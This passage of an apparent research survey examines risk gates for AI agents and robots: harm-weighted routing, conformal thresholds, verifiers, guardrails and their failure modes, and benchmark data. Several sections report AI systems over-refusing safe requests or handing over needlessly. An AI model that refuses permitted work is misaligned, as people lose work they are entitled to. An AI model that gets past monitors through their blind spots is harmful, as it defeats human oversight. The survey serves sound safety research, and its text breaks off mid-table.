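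The program calculates the probability for each object below the carried one by taking the area where their outlines overlap, as seen from above, and dividing it by the area of the smaller outline. A bottle held half over a tablet computer has a probability of 0.5. The model is too simple in some ways. For example, it gives a probability of 0 to a bottle that would land beside the tablet and roll into it.

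The researchers tested four paths for a simulated arm that carried one object across a table and placed it on another. They set the severity of hitting each object by hand, at 10 for fragile or important ones and 2 for the rest. They ran each path 60 times with a 25 percent chance of a drop, which gives about 15 drops per path:

| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total | Harm observed in simulation |
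|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The predictions correctly identified the safest path and the most harmful one, but they ranked path 1 as slightly safer than path 3, although path 1 caused about eight times as much harm. With so few drops, some of this may be due to chance.

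Path 2, the most harmful of the four, also has the best total, by 0.012. The researchers set the weight on predicted harm to 1 by hand. A small increase, to about 1.2, would have given path 3 the best total instead, as would any weight up to about 4.7. Path 3 caused one-fourteenth as much harm as path 2 and needed a slightly longer movement.

This method leaves out the probability of failure, so a gate would have to supply it. The gate could then use the predicted harm of a drop as c. It would still need the identity and fragility of every object, which the paper suggests vision-language models might estimate from camera images.

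### Choosing a route

Many gates offer only two routes, run or check. CASEL has six:

| Route | What happens | When the gate allows it | Errors assumed to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The action runs as proposed | Always | 100% |
| Verify | A checker examines the action | Always | 42% |
| Sandbox | The action runs first in an isolated copy | Reversible changes, or tools with a trial mode | 15% |
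| Clarify | The agent asks what the user meant | Always | Tested separately |
| Approve | A person decides | Actions that are hard or impossible to undo | 4% |
| Abstain | The agent does not act | Always | Not tested |

The gate first looks for problems that a check would not solve. If the instruction is too ambiguous, the agent asks the user. If the agent's information is out of date, it rereads the source. Otherwise, for each permitted route, the gate adds up the expected remaining harm, the computation required, and the demand on a person's time, then picks the route with the lowest total. This extends the routing rule to several checks.

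Suppose three actions each have a 20 percent chance of error. Reading a file has a consequence of 0.05, editing a shared document 0.5, and paying an invoice 0.9. Their risks are 0.01, 0.10 and 0.18. With the paper's standard costs, the agent reads the file directly, tries the edit in a sandbox and asks a person to approve the payment, whereas a confidence gate would treat all three alike.

The same costs imply that an irreversible action with a severe consequence runs directly when its risk is below about 0.035, goes to the verifier between 0.035 and 0.09, and goes to a person above 0.09. The main tests used costs about 58 percent as large, which lowers these limits in proportion.

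Which routes are available depends on how reversible the action is. The four classes of action are reading, reversible changes, changes that someone can compensate for, and irreversible changes. The agent can rehearse an edit to a document but usually not a bank transfer. *AURA-Eval* adds that a result can be technically reversible but not reversible in practice. A company can restore a deleted file, but it cannot make a customer forget a leaked one. For the household robot, a burn is harder to undo than a soup spill.

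In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, the route an action takes depends on the agent's authority and the applicable policy as well as on risk, so an agent may have to refuse even a low-risk action. The design also lets an agent proceed with a warning if some doubt remains but the action is reversible.

### What the CASEL simulation found

Zhang, Shen and colleagues compared gates in a simulation with 20 repetitions of 6,000 runs, each 20 actions long. Of the actions, 58 percent only read data, 28 percent were reversible and 14 percent irreversible. A run succeeded if none of its actions failed. The researchers counted a failure as serious if its consequence was at least 0.45.

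The four gates in this table could use the same checks and had the same average computing cost:

| | Successful runs | Runs with a serious failure | Average harm per run | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 29.5% | 32.8% | 0.428 | 0% |
| Verify every action | 58.8% | 15.5% | 0.180 | 0% |
| Confidence gate (ranks by p) | 48.8% | 14.8% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Consequence gate (ranks by c) | 43.5% | 4.4% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
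| Simple risk gate (ranks by p × c) | 46.3% | 5.8% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 47.0% | 7.0% | 0.123 | 8.7% |

Of the four gates, the confidence gate had the highest success rate but also by far the most runs with a serious failure, so a developer choosing by success rate would pick the most harmful gate. Verifying every action gave an even higher success rate with about twice the computation. Serious failures were still more than twice as common as with CASEL, because the verifier left 42 percent of errors uncorrected and the actions that could cause serious failures never reached a stronger check.

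Consequence alone is also a poor basis for choosing which actions to check. The consequence gate had the fewest serious failures, but its average harm was higher than the simple risk gate's and its success rate was the lowest of the four, because it used checks on actions whose failure would be serious but was unlikely.

CASEL reduced harm no more than the simple risk gate did, but it sent about 30 percent fewer actions to a person. When the researchers also counted people's time in matching the two, 6.2 percent of runs with the simple gate had a serious failure, compared with 7.0 percent with CASEL. A team that can estimate p and c may therefore get most of the benefit by multiplying them.

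Access to strong checks mattered more than the exact formula. When the researchers limited CASEL to the verifier, the share of runs with a serious failure rose from 7.0 to 15.5 percent. They attribute the full version's lower rate to matching the check to the action's reversibility. But the restricted version also lost the sandbox and the human approver, so the test does not separate the effect of knowing the reversibility class from that of having better checks.

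These results depend on the assumed strength of each check. The simulation assumes that human approval removes 96 percent of errors, but only 13.6 percent of Anthropic's paid testers rejected a plainly dangerous command. When the researchers halved the effectiveness of every check, the share of CASEL runs with a serious failure tripled to 21.0 percent, compared with 24.3 percent for the confidence gate. Halving the estimated consequences instead raised CASEL's share to 18.8 percent. The ranking held in both tests, but CASEL lost most of its advantage over the confidence gate when the checks were weak.

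Calibration had a smaller effect. Using raw scores instead of calibrated ones raised the share of runs with a serious failure by 1.2 points and the success rate by 0.8 points.

#### Ambiguous instructions

Uncertainty remains the right signal when the user's intention is unclear. In a separate test, 10 percent of actions lacked some information about what the user wanted, so the agent could carry out the command correctly and still do the wrong thing. Neither the verifier nor the sandbox could detect these errors. Asking the user reduced the share of runs with a serious failure from 19.1 to 8.4 percent, assuming that the question removed 95 percent of such errors and that the agent could usually tell when to ask. The simple risk gate, which had no signal for ambiguity, had a rate of 16.4 percent with the same amount of compute.

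#### The risk ledger

CASEL can also keep a ledger that adds up the estimated risk of every action that runs directly. Once the total would exceed a budget, the gate sends further actions to a check. This seems sensible because ten small risks can add up to a large one. The sum is valid even if the errors are not independent, because expected harms add.

In the simulation, the ledger raised the share of runs with a serious failure from 7.0 to 11.8 percent, and average harm from 0.123 to 0.167, at equal compute. Once the budget had run out, the gate checked harmless actions just because they came late in the run, which left fewer checks for dangerous ones. A household robot with such a ledger might ask permission to move a spoon in the evening after handing over a knife without asking that morning.

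The ledger also failed to guarantee that harm would stay within its budget. The proof requires each entry to be at least as large as the action's true expected harm. A calibrated estimate is right on average, so it is often too low for a single action, as it was for 54 percent of the actions that ran directly. With a budget of 0.04, harm from directly run actions was 10 percent over. The ledger also did not count harm that remained after checks, which was about half of the total.

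### Thresholds that bound an error rate

The routing rule minimizes expected loss if the estimates are right, but it does not guarantee any particular error rate. Conformal calibration uses held-out cases with known outcomes to choose a threshold that guarantees a limit on the error rate, even if the model's scores are poor probabilities. The main condition is exchangeability, which means that the new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones and that their order carries no information.

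*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, the confidence gate that asks the user when several candidate actions pass a threshold. The standard method for setting such a threshold uses instructions whose correct actions are known. Suppose developers have 99 of these and want the robot's shortlist to include the correct action 90 percent of the time. For each instruction, they subtract the model's probability for the correct action from 1, so a high value means the model was badly wrong. They sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest.

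The value for a new instruction is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 places before, between and after these values, so it has a 90 percent chance of being no higher than the 90th. If the 90th value is 0.7, the robot keeps every candidate that the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. The guarantee still holds if the model is poor, but the shortlists are longer, so the robot asks more often.

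The guarantee limits the average share of instructions for which the correct action is missing from the shortlist to 10 percent, provided the instructions are like those in the calibration set. It does not restrict which instructions those are, so the misses could all involve cups or all involve knives.

KnowNo also covers only the choice of plan, not its execution. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, object that it assumes the robot can carry out any plan it selects. Their gate predicts the outcomes of several possible movements and adds the option "none of the above". If several outcomes seem plausible, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements.

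A guarantee for each step also weakens over a long task. If each shortlist is correct 95 percent of the time, ten independent shortlists are all correct only about 60 percent of the time. Later steps also depend on earlier choices, which breaks exchangeability between steps. Yuan and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one calibration case and score it by its worst step, so the guarantee applies to the full sequence.

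#### CORA

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) calibrates its gate for harm instead of correctness. The gate checks the actions of a phone agent that taps, types and swipes. A model called the Guardian takes the user's goal, the screen and the proposed action as input and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is below the threshold, the action runs. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, selects between asking the user, making the agent reconsider, or aborting. The user's original goal stays fixed for both models, so that text in a pop-up cannot replace it.

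CORA uses conformal risk control, a version of conformal calibration that limits an average loss. The loss for a step is 1 if the action is harmful and runs, and 0 otherwise. The gate uses the highest threshold for which

(harmful actions that run in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration steps and α is the limit the user has chosen. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next action is harmful. With 1,075 steps and a limit of 5 percent, the calibration set may contain at most 52 harmful actions that run.

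In a test on 1,075 steps with that limit, the calibrated threshold was 0.952. The agent ran 89.95 percent of the proposed actions, and 26 of all the proposed actions (2.42 percent) were harmful and ran. That rate is well within the limit, but the paper calls the steps both a "calibration pool" and a "holdout", so it is unclear whether they were separate from the steps used to set the threshold.

A second test examined the Diagnostician at the same threshold and gave 5.67 percent, which is above the limit. Feng and colleagues do not explain the difference. The guarantee does not cover actions that the Guardian stopped and the Diagnostician then let through, and the higher figure may include them.

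The limit applies to harmful actions that run, as a share of all proposed actions, including those the gate stops. At one point the paper describes it as a share of only the actions that run, which is a stricter standard. On 150 tasks built to contain harm, harmful steps that ran made up 4.37 percent of all steps and 5.34 percent of the steps that ran. The guarantee did not strictly apply to these tasks, because people had written them separately from the calibration data.

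A per-step limit also allows a lot of harm over a long task. With a 5 percent limit, an agent that proposes 20 actions may run an average of one harmful action per task. For no more than one in 100 such tasks to include a harmful action, the limit would have to be about 0.05 percent per step. Setting that limit requires at least 1,999 calibration steps, even if no harmful action runs in any of them.

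CORA's practical benefit is harder to judge. On the 150 harmful tasks, its underlying phone agent, AutoGLM, ran harmful actions in 3.58 percent of steps without the gate and 4.37 percent with CORA. But AutoGLM alone ran only 44 percent of steps, while CORA ran 80 percent, so harm per executed step was higher without the gate, at 6.42 percent. The paper calls the share of steps that ran the "goal achievement rate", although a step can run without bringing the goal closer. On 20 ordinary tasks, AutoGLM completed six and CORA eight, a difference that could easily be chance. False alarms were rare on harmless tasks, where the gate called the Diagnostician in 0.42 percent of steps.

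### Why a bound on average harm can miss the gravest class

CORA counts every harmful action as 1, so sending an awkward message and giving away a bank password count equally toward its limit. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 could cause grave harm. A 5 percent limit permits 500 harmful actions, so the agent could get all 100 wrong and still use only a fifth of the limit.

Weighting the loss by consequence helps, but a limit on the average loss can still allow every grave action to fail. According to *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), conformal risk control can limit the average of any bounded loss that moves in one direction as the threshold changes, so developers can score each failure by its consequence, from 0 to 1, instead of counting every failure as 1. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are grave, each grave failure counts as 1, and the other actions cause no harm.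 If all 100 grave actions fail, the average loss is 0.01, which is within a limit of 0.02.

*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) makes the same objection to treatment policies that are safe on average but unsafe whenever they recommend surgery. It argues for a guarantee that holds for each action when the system chooses it.

*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) notes that the guarantee provably cannot hold for every individual case without assumptions about how the data arise, so it is usually made for groups instead. Mondrian conformal prediction sets a separate threshold for each group, but the groups must not overlap. A household robot with one group for knives and another for children nearby would need a third for knives near children. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends the approach to other kinds of loss to protect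 rare or high-stakes cases that an overall average may leave uncontrolled.

Setting a separate threshold for each class requires enough calibration cases in that class. Under CORA's formula, a 1 percent limit requires at least 99 cases, and with exactly 99 the gate may not let any harmful ones through. Grave requests are rare, so developers would again have to oversample them. Until they have enough, no threshold for that class can meet the limit, and every grave action goes to the safer check.

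Another approach is to limit CVaR, the average harm in the worst cases, and *Conformal Risk Training* extends the method to do this. In the example with 100 grave failures in 10,000 actions, the worst 5 percent is 500 actions, and their average harm is 0.2, compared with 0.01 across all actions. With a CVaR limit of 0.02, that threshold would be rejected.

Conformal risk control limits harm on average over many possible calibration sets, so any one set can produce a threshold that is too loose. CASEL's optional threshold gives a stricter guarantee. It limits harm with 90 percent confidence for the particular calibration set used, though still only on average over all directly executed actions. With 40,000 simulated records, the tightest limit CASEL could reliably certify was 0.014, although the actual harm was 0.0035. With 160,000 records, the limit fell to 0.009, but very few household robots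 will have that many independent records.

### How the errors of a gate multiply

A failure on a high-risk task can get past a gate in two ways. The gate may let the action run, or it may send the action to a check that does not repair it. The number of failures left is

failures left = N × (1 − g × r)

where N is the number of failures without a gate, g is the share of them that the gate sends to the check, and r is the share of those that the check repairs.

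In the 1,000-task example, the new version of the robot fails 40 high-risk tasks. Suppose a gate catches 90 percent of these and the check repairs 80 percent of what it receives. The gate sends 36 to the check and misses four. The check repairs about 29 and leaves about seven, so about 11 failures remain. That is fewer than the old version's 20, but the reduction from 40 is about 72 percent, well below the 90 percent that the gate catches.

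Developers can also use the formula to decide whether to improve the gate or the check. Making the gate perfect would leave eight of the 40 failures, compared with four if the check were made perfect instead. If the check were as weak as GPT-4 was in the blocks experiment, and every error it found were repaired, about 34 failures would remain, and improving the gate would barely reduce that number.

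The two rates have to be measured on the same failures. A team might find that the check repairs 80 percent of ordinary mistakes, such as a missing step, and use that as r, but the failures the gate sends to the check could be harder. Samani and Atkeson warn that language models can make similar errors when they share training data or context, and cite a study of molecule design in which every model tested underestimated the same quantity. If the planner, the gate and the check all rely on one model that does not recognise that a glass dish is unsafe on a hot stove, the planner will propose putting one there, the gate will score the action as harmless, and the check would approve it even if the gate had sent it on.

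## Evidence on the checks: verifiers, repairs, refusals and requests for help

A risk gate reduces harm only if the check behind it detects the danger and leads to a better action. Most published tests run the check on every plan or action, without a gate, so they measure the check alone. The results depend on how the check detects danger and on whether the agent then stops, repairs its plan or asks a person.

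### Stopping a plan or repairing it

Suppose the household robot attempts 100 tasks with knives and hot pans. Without a check, it completes 70 safely, completes 20 dangerously, and fails dangerously in the other 10. A check then detects 24 of the 30 dangerous plans in advance, 16 that would have reached the goal and 8 that would not, and raises no false alarms. The robot can stop each time, or it can revise the plan and stop only if the revision fails. If 18 of the 24 revisions work, the results are:

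| Response to a detected danger | Goal reached | Goal reached safely | Dangerous runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| Stop | 74 | 70 | 6 |
| Repair if possible, otherwise stop | 92 | 88 | 6 |

Stopping removes most of the danger, but it can't add a safe success, and the success rate falls because 16 of the stopped plans would have reached the goal. Repair removes the same danger and turns 18 bad plans into safe successes. It also carries a risk that stopping does not, because the robot goes on acting. If two of the 18 repairs introduced a new danger, eight dangerous runs would remain instead of six. (All these numbers are invented.)

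*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail for household robots that can block a dangerous action or add a missing one. Before each action, a vision-language model writes short executable tests, such as one that checks for a fork in the microwave the robot is about to turn on. If a test finds a danger, the guardrail blocks the action. The model also derives timing rules from the instruction, such as turning the stove off within two steps of turning it on. If the robot breaks one of these rules, the guardrail inserts the missing action and returns to the original plan.

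The researchers compared it with ThinkSafe, an earlier guardrail in which a language model judges each action and blocks those it considers harmful. Averaged over three simulated household planners, all using GPT-4o, the results were:

| | No guardrail | ThinkSafe | RoboSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions carried out | 84.1% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Tasks with a timing hazard completed safely | 8.0% | 4.0% | 32.0% |
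| Harmless tasks completed | 96.2% | 24.1% | 89.0% |

The two guardrails did about equally well on harmful instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. Such instructions have no safe version, so blocking them is right. Tasks with timing hazards are legitimate but need an extra step, and the guardrail that could add that step completed eight times as many of them as the other. Blocking may even leave the hazard in place, since a robot that halts after lighting the stove leaves it burning.

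ThinkSafe also blocked many harmless actions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repair. RoboSafe's starting examples came from the same benchmark as the test tasks, which may have helped it. It still failed about two-thirds of the tasks with timing hazards. RoboSafe's reported running time of 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.13 without a guardrail, is hard to explain if it includes a call to a vision-language model.

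### Checks based on rules

A rejection is more useful to a planner if it comes with a reason. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* presents VIRF, a system in which a language model writes the plan and a program called the Logic Tutor checks it against a formal set of safety rules. If the plan breaks a rule, the tutor explains the cause and the planner revises the plan. For the household robot, the explanation might be that the bowl is metal and metal can spark in a microwave, so the planner knows to look for a glass one.

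In tests on home safety tasks, VIRF took no hazardous actions and met 77.3 percent of the goal conditions, the highest share of any method compared. A task can have several goal conditions, so the share of tasks fully completed may be lower. VIRF needed 1.1 rounds of correction on average, so the explanations usually worked the first time.

The tutor applies its rules consistently, but it can't reject a plan for a hazard that no rule covers. The researchers therefore drew rules from real-world documents to fill gaps in existing benchmarks. The tutor also depends on an accurate description of the scene. If the camera system labels the metal bowl as ceramic, the tutor will approve the plan.

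#### Checking whether an action is possible

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler, rule-based check. About 250 lines of code track what the robot has found, opened and picked up. If the planner tries to take a potato out of a closed fridge, the program blocks the action and gives a specific reason. A language model then rewrites only the unfinished part of the current sub-goal, such as fetching the potato.

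When the researchers caused failures partway through tasks, this local repair worked as reliably as rewriting the whole plan and needed 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer calls to the language model. The check takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan. Placing it in front of other planners raised the share of steps that the simulator carried out successfully by up to 11 percentage points. That share could rise simply because the check removes impossible steps, so the increase is weak evidence that the robot finishes more tasks.

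The rules that Bui and colleagues list for what they call a safety monitor cover whether an action is possible, not whether it is harmful. A plan to find a fork, open the microwave, put the fork inside and turn the microwave on could satisfy all of them.

The check could still prevent harm when the impossible step is a safety step. In *ResponsibleRobotBench*, GPT-4o mini's 52 unsafe plant-watering plans left out picking up the power strip before placing it. One of SAGE's rules requires the robot to be holding an object before placing it. A check with that rule would reject all 52 plans, and the planner would only have to add the missing step.

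#### Hazards inside a high-level step

A correct rule can also miss a danger that the plan does not mention. Suppose a robot may not enter a construction area, and its plan says only "go to the hall". A monitor that checks the plan as written detects no violation, even if the shortest route runs through the construction area. *GARV* uses a map to expand each high-level step into the places the robot would pass through, then applies the same rule to the full route.

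The researchers tested this on 28 cases, 12 of which they had designed to contain a hidden hazard. The monitor accepted all 12 plans as written and rejected all 12 after the expansion. It also gave the right verdict on 14 safe plans and two openly unsafe ones. The result confirms that the method works, but because the hidden hazards were put there by design, it doesn't show how common such hazards are.

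A second test used a language model to write the plans and another system to generate the safety rules. In 14 cases, the expansion exposed two hidden hazards, but five produced no verdict because of errors in how the programs passed actions to each other. A robot with such a check needs a default for when there is no verdict, and for high-risk actions that default should be to stop or ask.

GARV can also look for a safer route. In 90 trials on simulated maps, it found one in 72 and showed that none existed within the permitted length in the other 18. Deleting the forbidden area from the map gave the same answer in all 90, so GARV had no advantage for a rule this simple. Its guarantees assume that the map is accurate and that the robot follows the chosen route.

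Hidden hazards are a problem for the gate as well as the check. If the household robot's plan is "fetch the scissors", a gate that scores only those words may miss that the route back passes a crawling baby, in which case the action will never reach the check. The robot should expand the plan before the gate scores it.

### Language models as verifiers

Writing rules for every situation is hard, so many systems use a language model as the verifier, often the same model that wrote the plan. This can work because models can identify many dangers that they fail to avoid when acting. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* measured this gap using 328 cases in which a software agent had done something risky.

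In the first test, the model read a short summary, such as an agent deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they mattered, and judged whether this was risky. In the second, it judged the full record of the agent's actions. In the third, it took over just before the risky action and decided what to do next. The researchers then repeated the third test with safety instructions in the prompt, and again with a verifier. Results for five of the models were:

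| Model | Saw the risk in a summary | Saw the risk in the full record | Acted safely | Acted safely with safety prompt | Acted safely with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

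The verifier was a second copy of the same model. Before it judged a proposed action, another copy summarised the situation, because the models identified risks much better from summaries. In one example about sharing financial data, the verifier flagged the date range when it had no summary, but with the summary it flagged that the agent was about to send sensitive information without the user's consent.

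Across the eight models tested with the verifier, the average share of safe actions rose from 14 percent with no help to 45 percent with the safety prompt and 69 percent with the verifier. In tests on GPT-4o mini, most of the gain came from a single round of criticism.

The first two tests exaggerate how well the models recognise danger, because every case was risky and a model that called everything risky would have scored 100 percent. The cases also came from runs in which earlier agents had acted dangerously, so the low rates of safe action do not describe ordinary work. With the verifier, seven of the eight models scored within 0.12 points of their score with the safety prompt on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 3, and GPT-4o mini gained 0.33. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may act on their knowledge more reliably.

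#### Self-verification on household tasks

Self-verification did much less for a household planner. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, tested it on tasks from *IS-Bench*, using a vision-language model with 32 billion parameters. They compared the untrained model, the same model with self-verification, and a version they had trained to act more safely:

| | 32 test tasks: success | 32 test tasks: safe success | 138 tasks with new objects: success | 138 tasks with new objects: safe success |
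|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 65.6% | 3.1% | 80.3% | 4.8% |
| With self-verification | 60.7% | 7.1% | 65.1% | 8.2% |
| After safety training | 59.4% | 28.1% | 69.4% | 46.9% |

Self-verification's gain on the 32 tasks could easily be due to chance, since the percentages are consistent with one safe success in 32 runs and two in 28. On a third set of tasks, which added a distracting object to each scene, self-verification cut the success rate from 89.9 to 69.3 percent and left safe success almost unchanged, at 5.3 percent compared with 5.1.

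The training method corrects the planner before it is deployed. When the planner breaks a safety condition in simulation, the program rewinds to the step responsible, GPT-4o gives a hint, and the planner proposes a safer action. The researchers then train the planner to prefer that action over the original one without the hint. The trained planner needs no verifier, and a gate placed after it would have fewer dangerous actions to catch.

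The results on the 32 tasks may be slightly optimistic, because Lee and colleagues used the same tasks to choose which version of the trained model to report. The method also needs a simulator that can rewind exactly, which is impossible in a real kitchen. Ten of the trained model's 32 runs still reached the goal unsafely, and nine of those left a hazard unresolved at the end, such as a running tap. Adding a check just before the robot declares a task finished might catch most of these unsafe runs.

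### Verifiers that share the planner's blind spots

These two sets of results suggest that a verifier based on the planner's own model helps when the model can recognise a danger but fails to act on it. In the software cases, all the evidence was in the text, and the models nearly always recognised the risk in a summary. In the household tasks, the model had to detect something like a stain on a plate. If it misses the stain while planning, it will probably miss it again while checking. Other differences between the tests may also have contributed.

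Suppose a verifier misses 20 percent of dangerous plans on a general test, and the household robot's planner produces 30 dangerous plans. If the verifier's misses are unrelated to the planner's mistakes, about 6 of the 30 will get through. But if the planner produced 20 of them because it lacked the information that a certain dish shatters on a hot stove, and the verifier lacks this information too, at least 20 will get through. The general test would not reveal this shared gap, so developers need to test the verifier on the planner's own mistakes.

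In *MADRA*, three language models debate whether an instruction is safe, and a fourth, the critic, scores their arguments for logic, evidence, clarity and how well they identify risks. The debate ends when the three agree or, if they do not, with a majority vote. *MADRA* argues that the critic is less prone to the debaters' biases because judging an argument is easier than producing one, and because the critic has to fill in fixed scores instead of giving an open-ended opinion.

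Their results give this only limited support. They call a strong critic the cornerstone of the system, but in one comparison with the same three debaters, the older GPT-3.5 did better as the critic than GPT-4o (apparently the smaller GPT-4o mini). With GPT-3.5, the system rejected 93.5 percent of dangerous instructions and 12.2 percent of safe ones, compared with 92.0 and 29.5 percent with the newer model. The comparison does not measure whether the critic and the debaters miss the same hazards, and the researchers acknowledge that the system may fail on hazards outside the models' knowledge.

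A rule-based program also has blind spots, but from different causes, such as a missing rule or an outdated map. Pairing it with a language model should therefore catch more errors than pairing two copies of one model, unless both rely on the same faulty description of the scene.

### Refusing safe requests

A verifier that rejects everything catches every danger, so developers also need to know how often it rejects safe requests. MADRA's benchmark has 400 dangerous instructions and 400 safe ones that resemble them, such as putting a metal bowl and a ceramic bowl in the microwave. In their comparison of models, the researchers report these rejection rates:

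| Model | Instructions | No safety prompt | Safety prompt | MADRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Dangerous | 70.1% | 92.9% | 96.8% |
| | Safe | 0.0% | 23.8% | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dangerous | 67.4% | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| | Safe | 0.0% | 31.5% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Dangerous | 25.3% | 80.7% | 92.1% |
| | Safe | 1.5% | 45.6% | 28.2% |

The debate did better than the safety prompt on both kinds of instruction for all three models, but it still refused far more safe requests than the models did without a safety prompt. This matters because most real requests are safe. If 100 of 10,000 household requests were dangerous, then at GPT-4o's rates the debate would reject about 97 of them, compared with 70 for the model without a safety prompt. It would also reject about 1,515 safe requests, or more than 50 for each additional dangerous request it caught.

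A risk gate can reduce the number of safe requests that the debate rejects. If the gate sent 90 percent of the dangerous requests and 10 percent of the safe ones to the debate, the debate would reject about 87 dangerous requests and 151 safe ones. The figure of 151 may be too low, because the safe requests that a gate sends on will tend to resemble dangerous ones, as the ceramic bowl request does. The debate also takes 10 to 15 seconds, so *MADRA* recommends it for infrequent, high-stakes decisions.

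Checking every action separately makes false alarms more damaging, because one wrong block can end a task. If a check wrongly blocks 16 percent of harmless actions, a plan with eight harmless actions has about a 25 percent chance of passing every check. With ThinkSafe, the completion rate on harmless tasks fell to about a quarter of its previous level, though the results don't show how many wrong blocks each task involved.

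Safety prompts can have opposite effects on different planners. *ResponsibleRobotBench* tested prompts that emphasise avoiding a risk, for example by telling the robot to move the flour away before it lights a candle. On four tasks with 100 runs each, the prompts lowered GPT-4o's safe success rate by 38 percentage points. Runs that ended safely with the task unfinished rose from 7 to 52 percent, so the total share of runs that ended safely rose by only 7 points.

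With the same kind of prompt, Qwen 7B's safe success rate rose from 19 to 47 percent. The smaller model may have needed the reminder, while GPT-4o became less likely to finish tasks it could already do. Some unfinished runs were failures partway through the task rather than refusals. For example, a robot might move the flour and then fail to light the candle.

Newer models are also often too cautious. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,632 cases, made up of single images and image sequences of robots at work. The model had to choose whether to proceed, proceed with precautions, ask for missing information or refuse. In the sequences, it could also recover from a failure or hand over to a person. In sequences where the robot could safely proceed, Claude Opus 5.5 chose a different response 42 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 26 percent. Both almost never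 agreed to a harmful request.

### Recovering, handing over or carrying on

In 99 of the sequences, the robot can fix what has gone wrong, and in 53 a person has to step in. Claude Opus 5.5 handed 22 percent of the fixable cases to a person, while the open-source Qwen3.5-35B tried to recover by itself in 85 percent of the cases that needed a person. An unnecessary handover wastes someone's time, but failing to hand over can cause an injury, so an accuracy score that counts the two mistakes equally measures risk poorly. Too many handovers can also become dangerous, because people who receive constant requests stop reading them.

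Safety training can replace unwarranted recovery attempts with unnecessary handovers. After Cui and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 40,000 examples, its share of fully correct decisions on the sequences rose from 13.1 to 27.4 percent. It stopped trying to recover in cases that needed a person, but it handed over 56 percent of the fixable cases, up from 7 percent. The published error rates imply that the trained model got the whole decision right in about 2 of the 99 fixable cases, compared with about 47 for Claude Opus 5.5.

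A model can choose the right response and still propose a bad repair. In cases where the robot could continue only with precautions, and GPT-6 Astra both chose to do so and correctly identified the risk, it still proposed an unsuitable action or inadequate precautions 27 percent of the time.

The benchmark has limits as evidence about real robots. The images come from AI-generated videos, and the models only describe what they would do. Whether a robot could have recovered is also partly a matter of opinion, although the majority vote of three additional experts matched the reference answer for 92 percent of the sequences in a sample.

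#### Asking for help

*ResponsibleRobotBench* tested requests for help in simulation. In one task, the robot has to cut fruit while a person's hand is too close to the knife. GPT-4o recognised the danger to the person in all 100 runs, asked for help in 88, and cut the fruit safely in 80. GPT-4o mini also recognised the danger in all 100 runs but never asked for help. It cut the fruit every time, and every run ended unsafely.

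The success rate did not reflect the benefit of asking for help. Across the two tasks with a person at risk, GPT-4o reached the goal in 94 percent of runs whether or not it had the option to ask. Its safe success rate was 88 percent with the option and zero without it. Some of this difference may not come from asking, because adding the option to the list of actions changed the results even for a model that never used it. The simulated helper always responded in a fixed way, whereas a real person may be out of the room.

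The benchmark's cost score favours the planner that could not ask for help. Each request adds 10,000 points, the same as the penalty for an unsafe or unfinished run, while an ordinary robot action adds 100. GPT-4o's average cost on these tasks rose from 10,200 without the help option to 10,750 with it, although most runs had become safe. Raising the penalty for unsafe or unfinished runs by more than about 6 percent would make the score favour asking, and most people would consider a knife injury more than 6 percent worse than an interruption.

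GPT-4o also sometimes asked for help more than once in the same run. In the fruit-cutting task, it asked 168 times in 88 runs, and all 80 repeat requests came from 28 of those runs. A person can move their hand away from the knife when asked, but asking again will not help a robot that keeps failing to grip the fruit. A developer could limit the robot to one request per hazard and have it put the knife down if it still can't continue.

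## Experiments with gates on robots and in simulated environments

The most direct test of a risk gate would run one robot on the same tasks with and without the gate, and compare both its success rate and its risk-weighted failure. Five experiments from 2026 put gates on real or simulated robots, but none reports risk-weighted failure. Their results are counts of collisions, broken rules, failed tasks or badly chosen routes, with every case weighted equally. The published figures for one experiment are, however, detailed enough to calculate a weighted result.

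### A robot that follows people more persistently

In *TRACE*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated robot that has to follow one person, identified by a description, while similar-looking people walk nearby. A network plans the robot's next eight movements from the camera images, the robot carries out the first, and the network plans again. An episode succeeds if it does not end in a collision and the robot stays at a suitable distance from the right person.

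The researchers first trained the robot on example runs. They then trained it further by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for each step spent following the person and a penalty of 5 for a collision. Finally, they added a gate. The results on 1,380 episodes were:

| | Success | Collision | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
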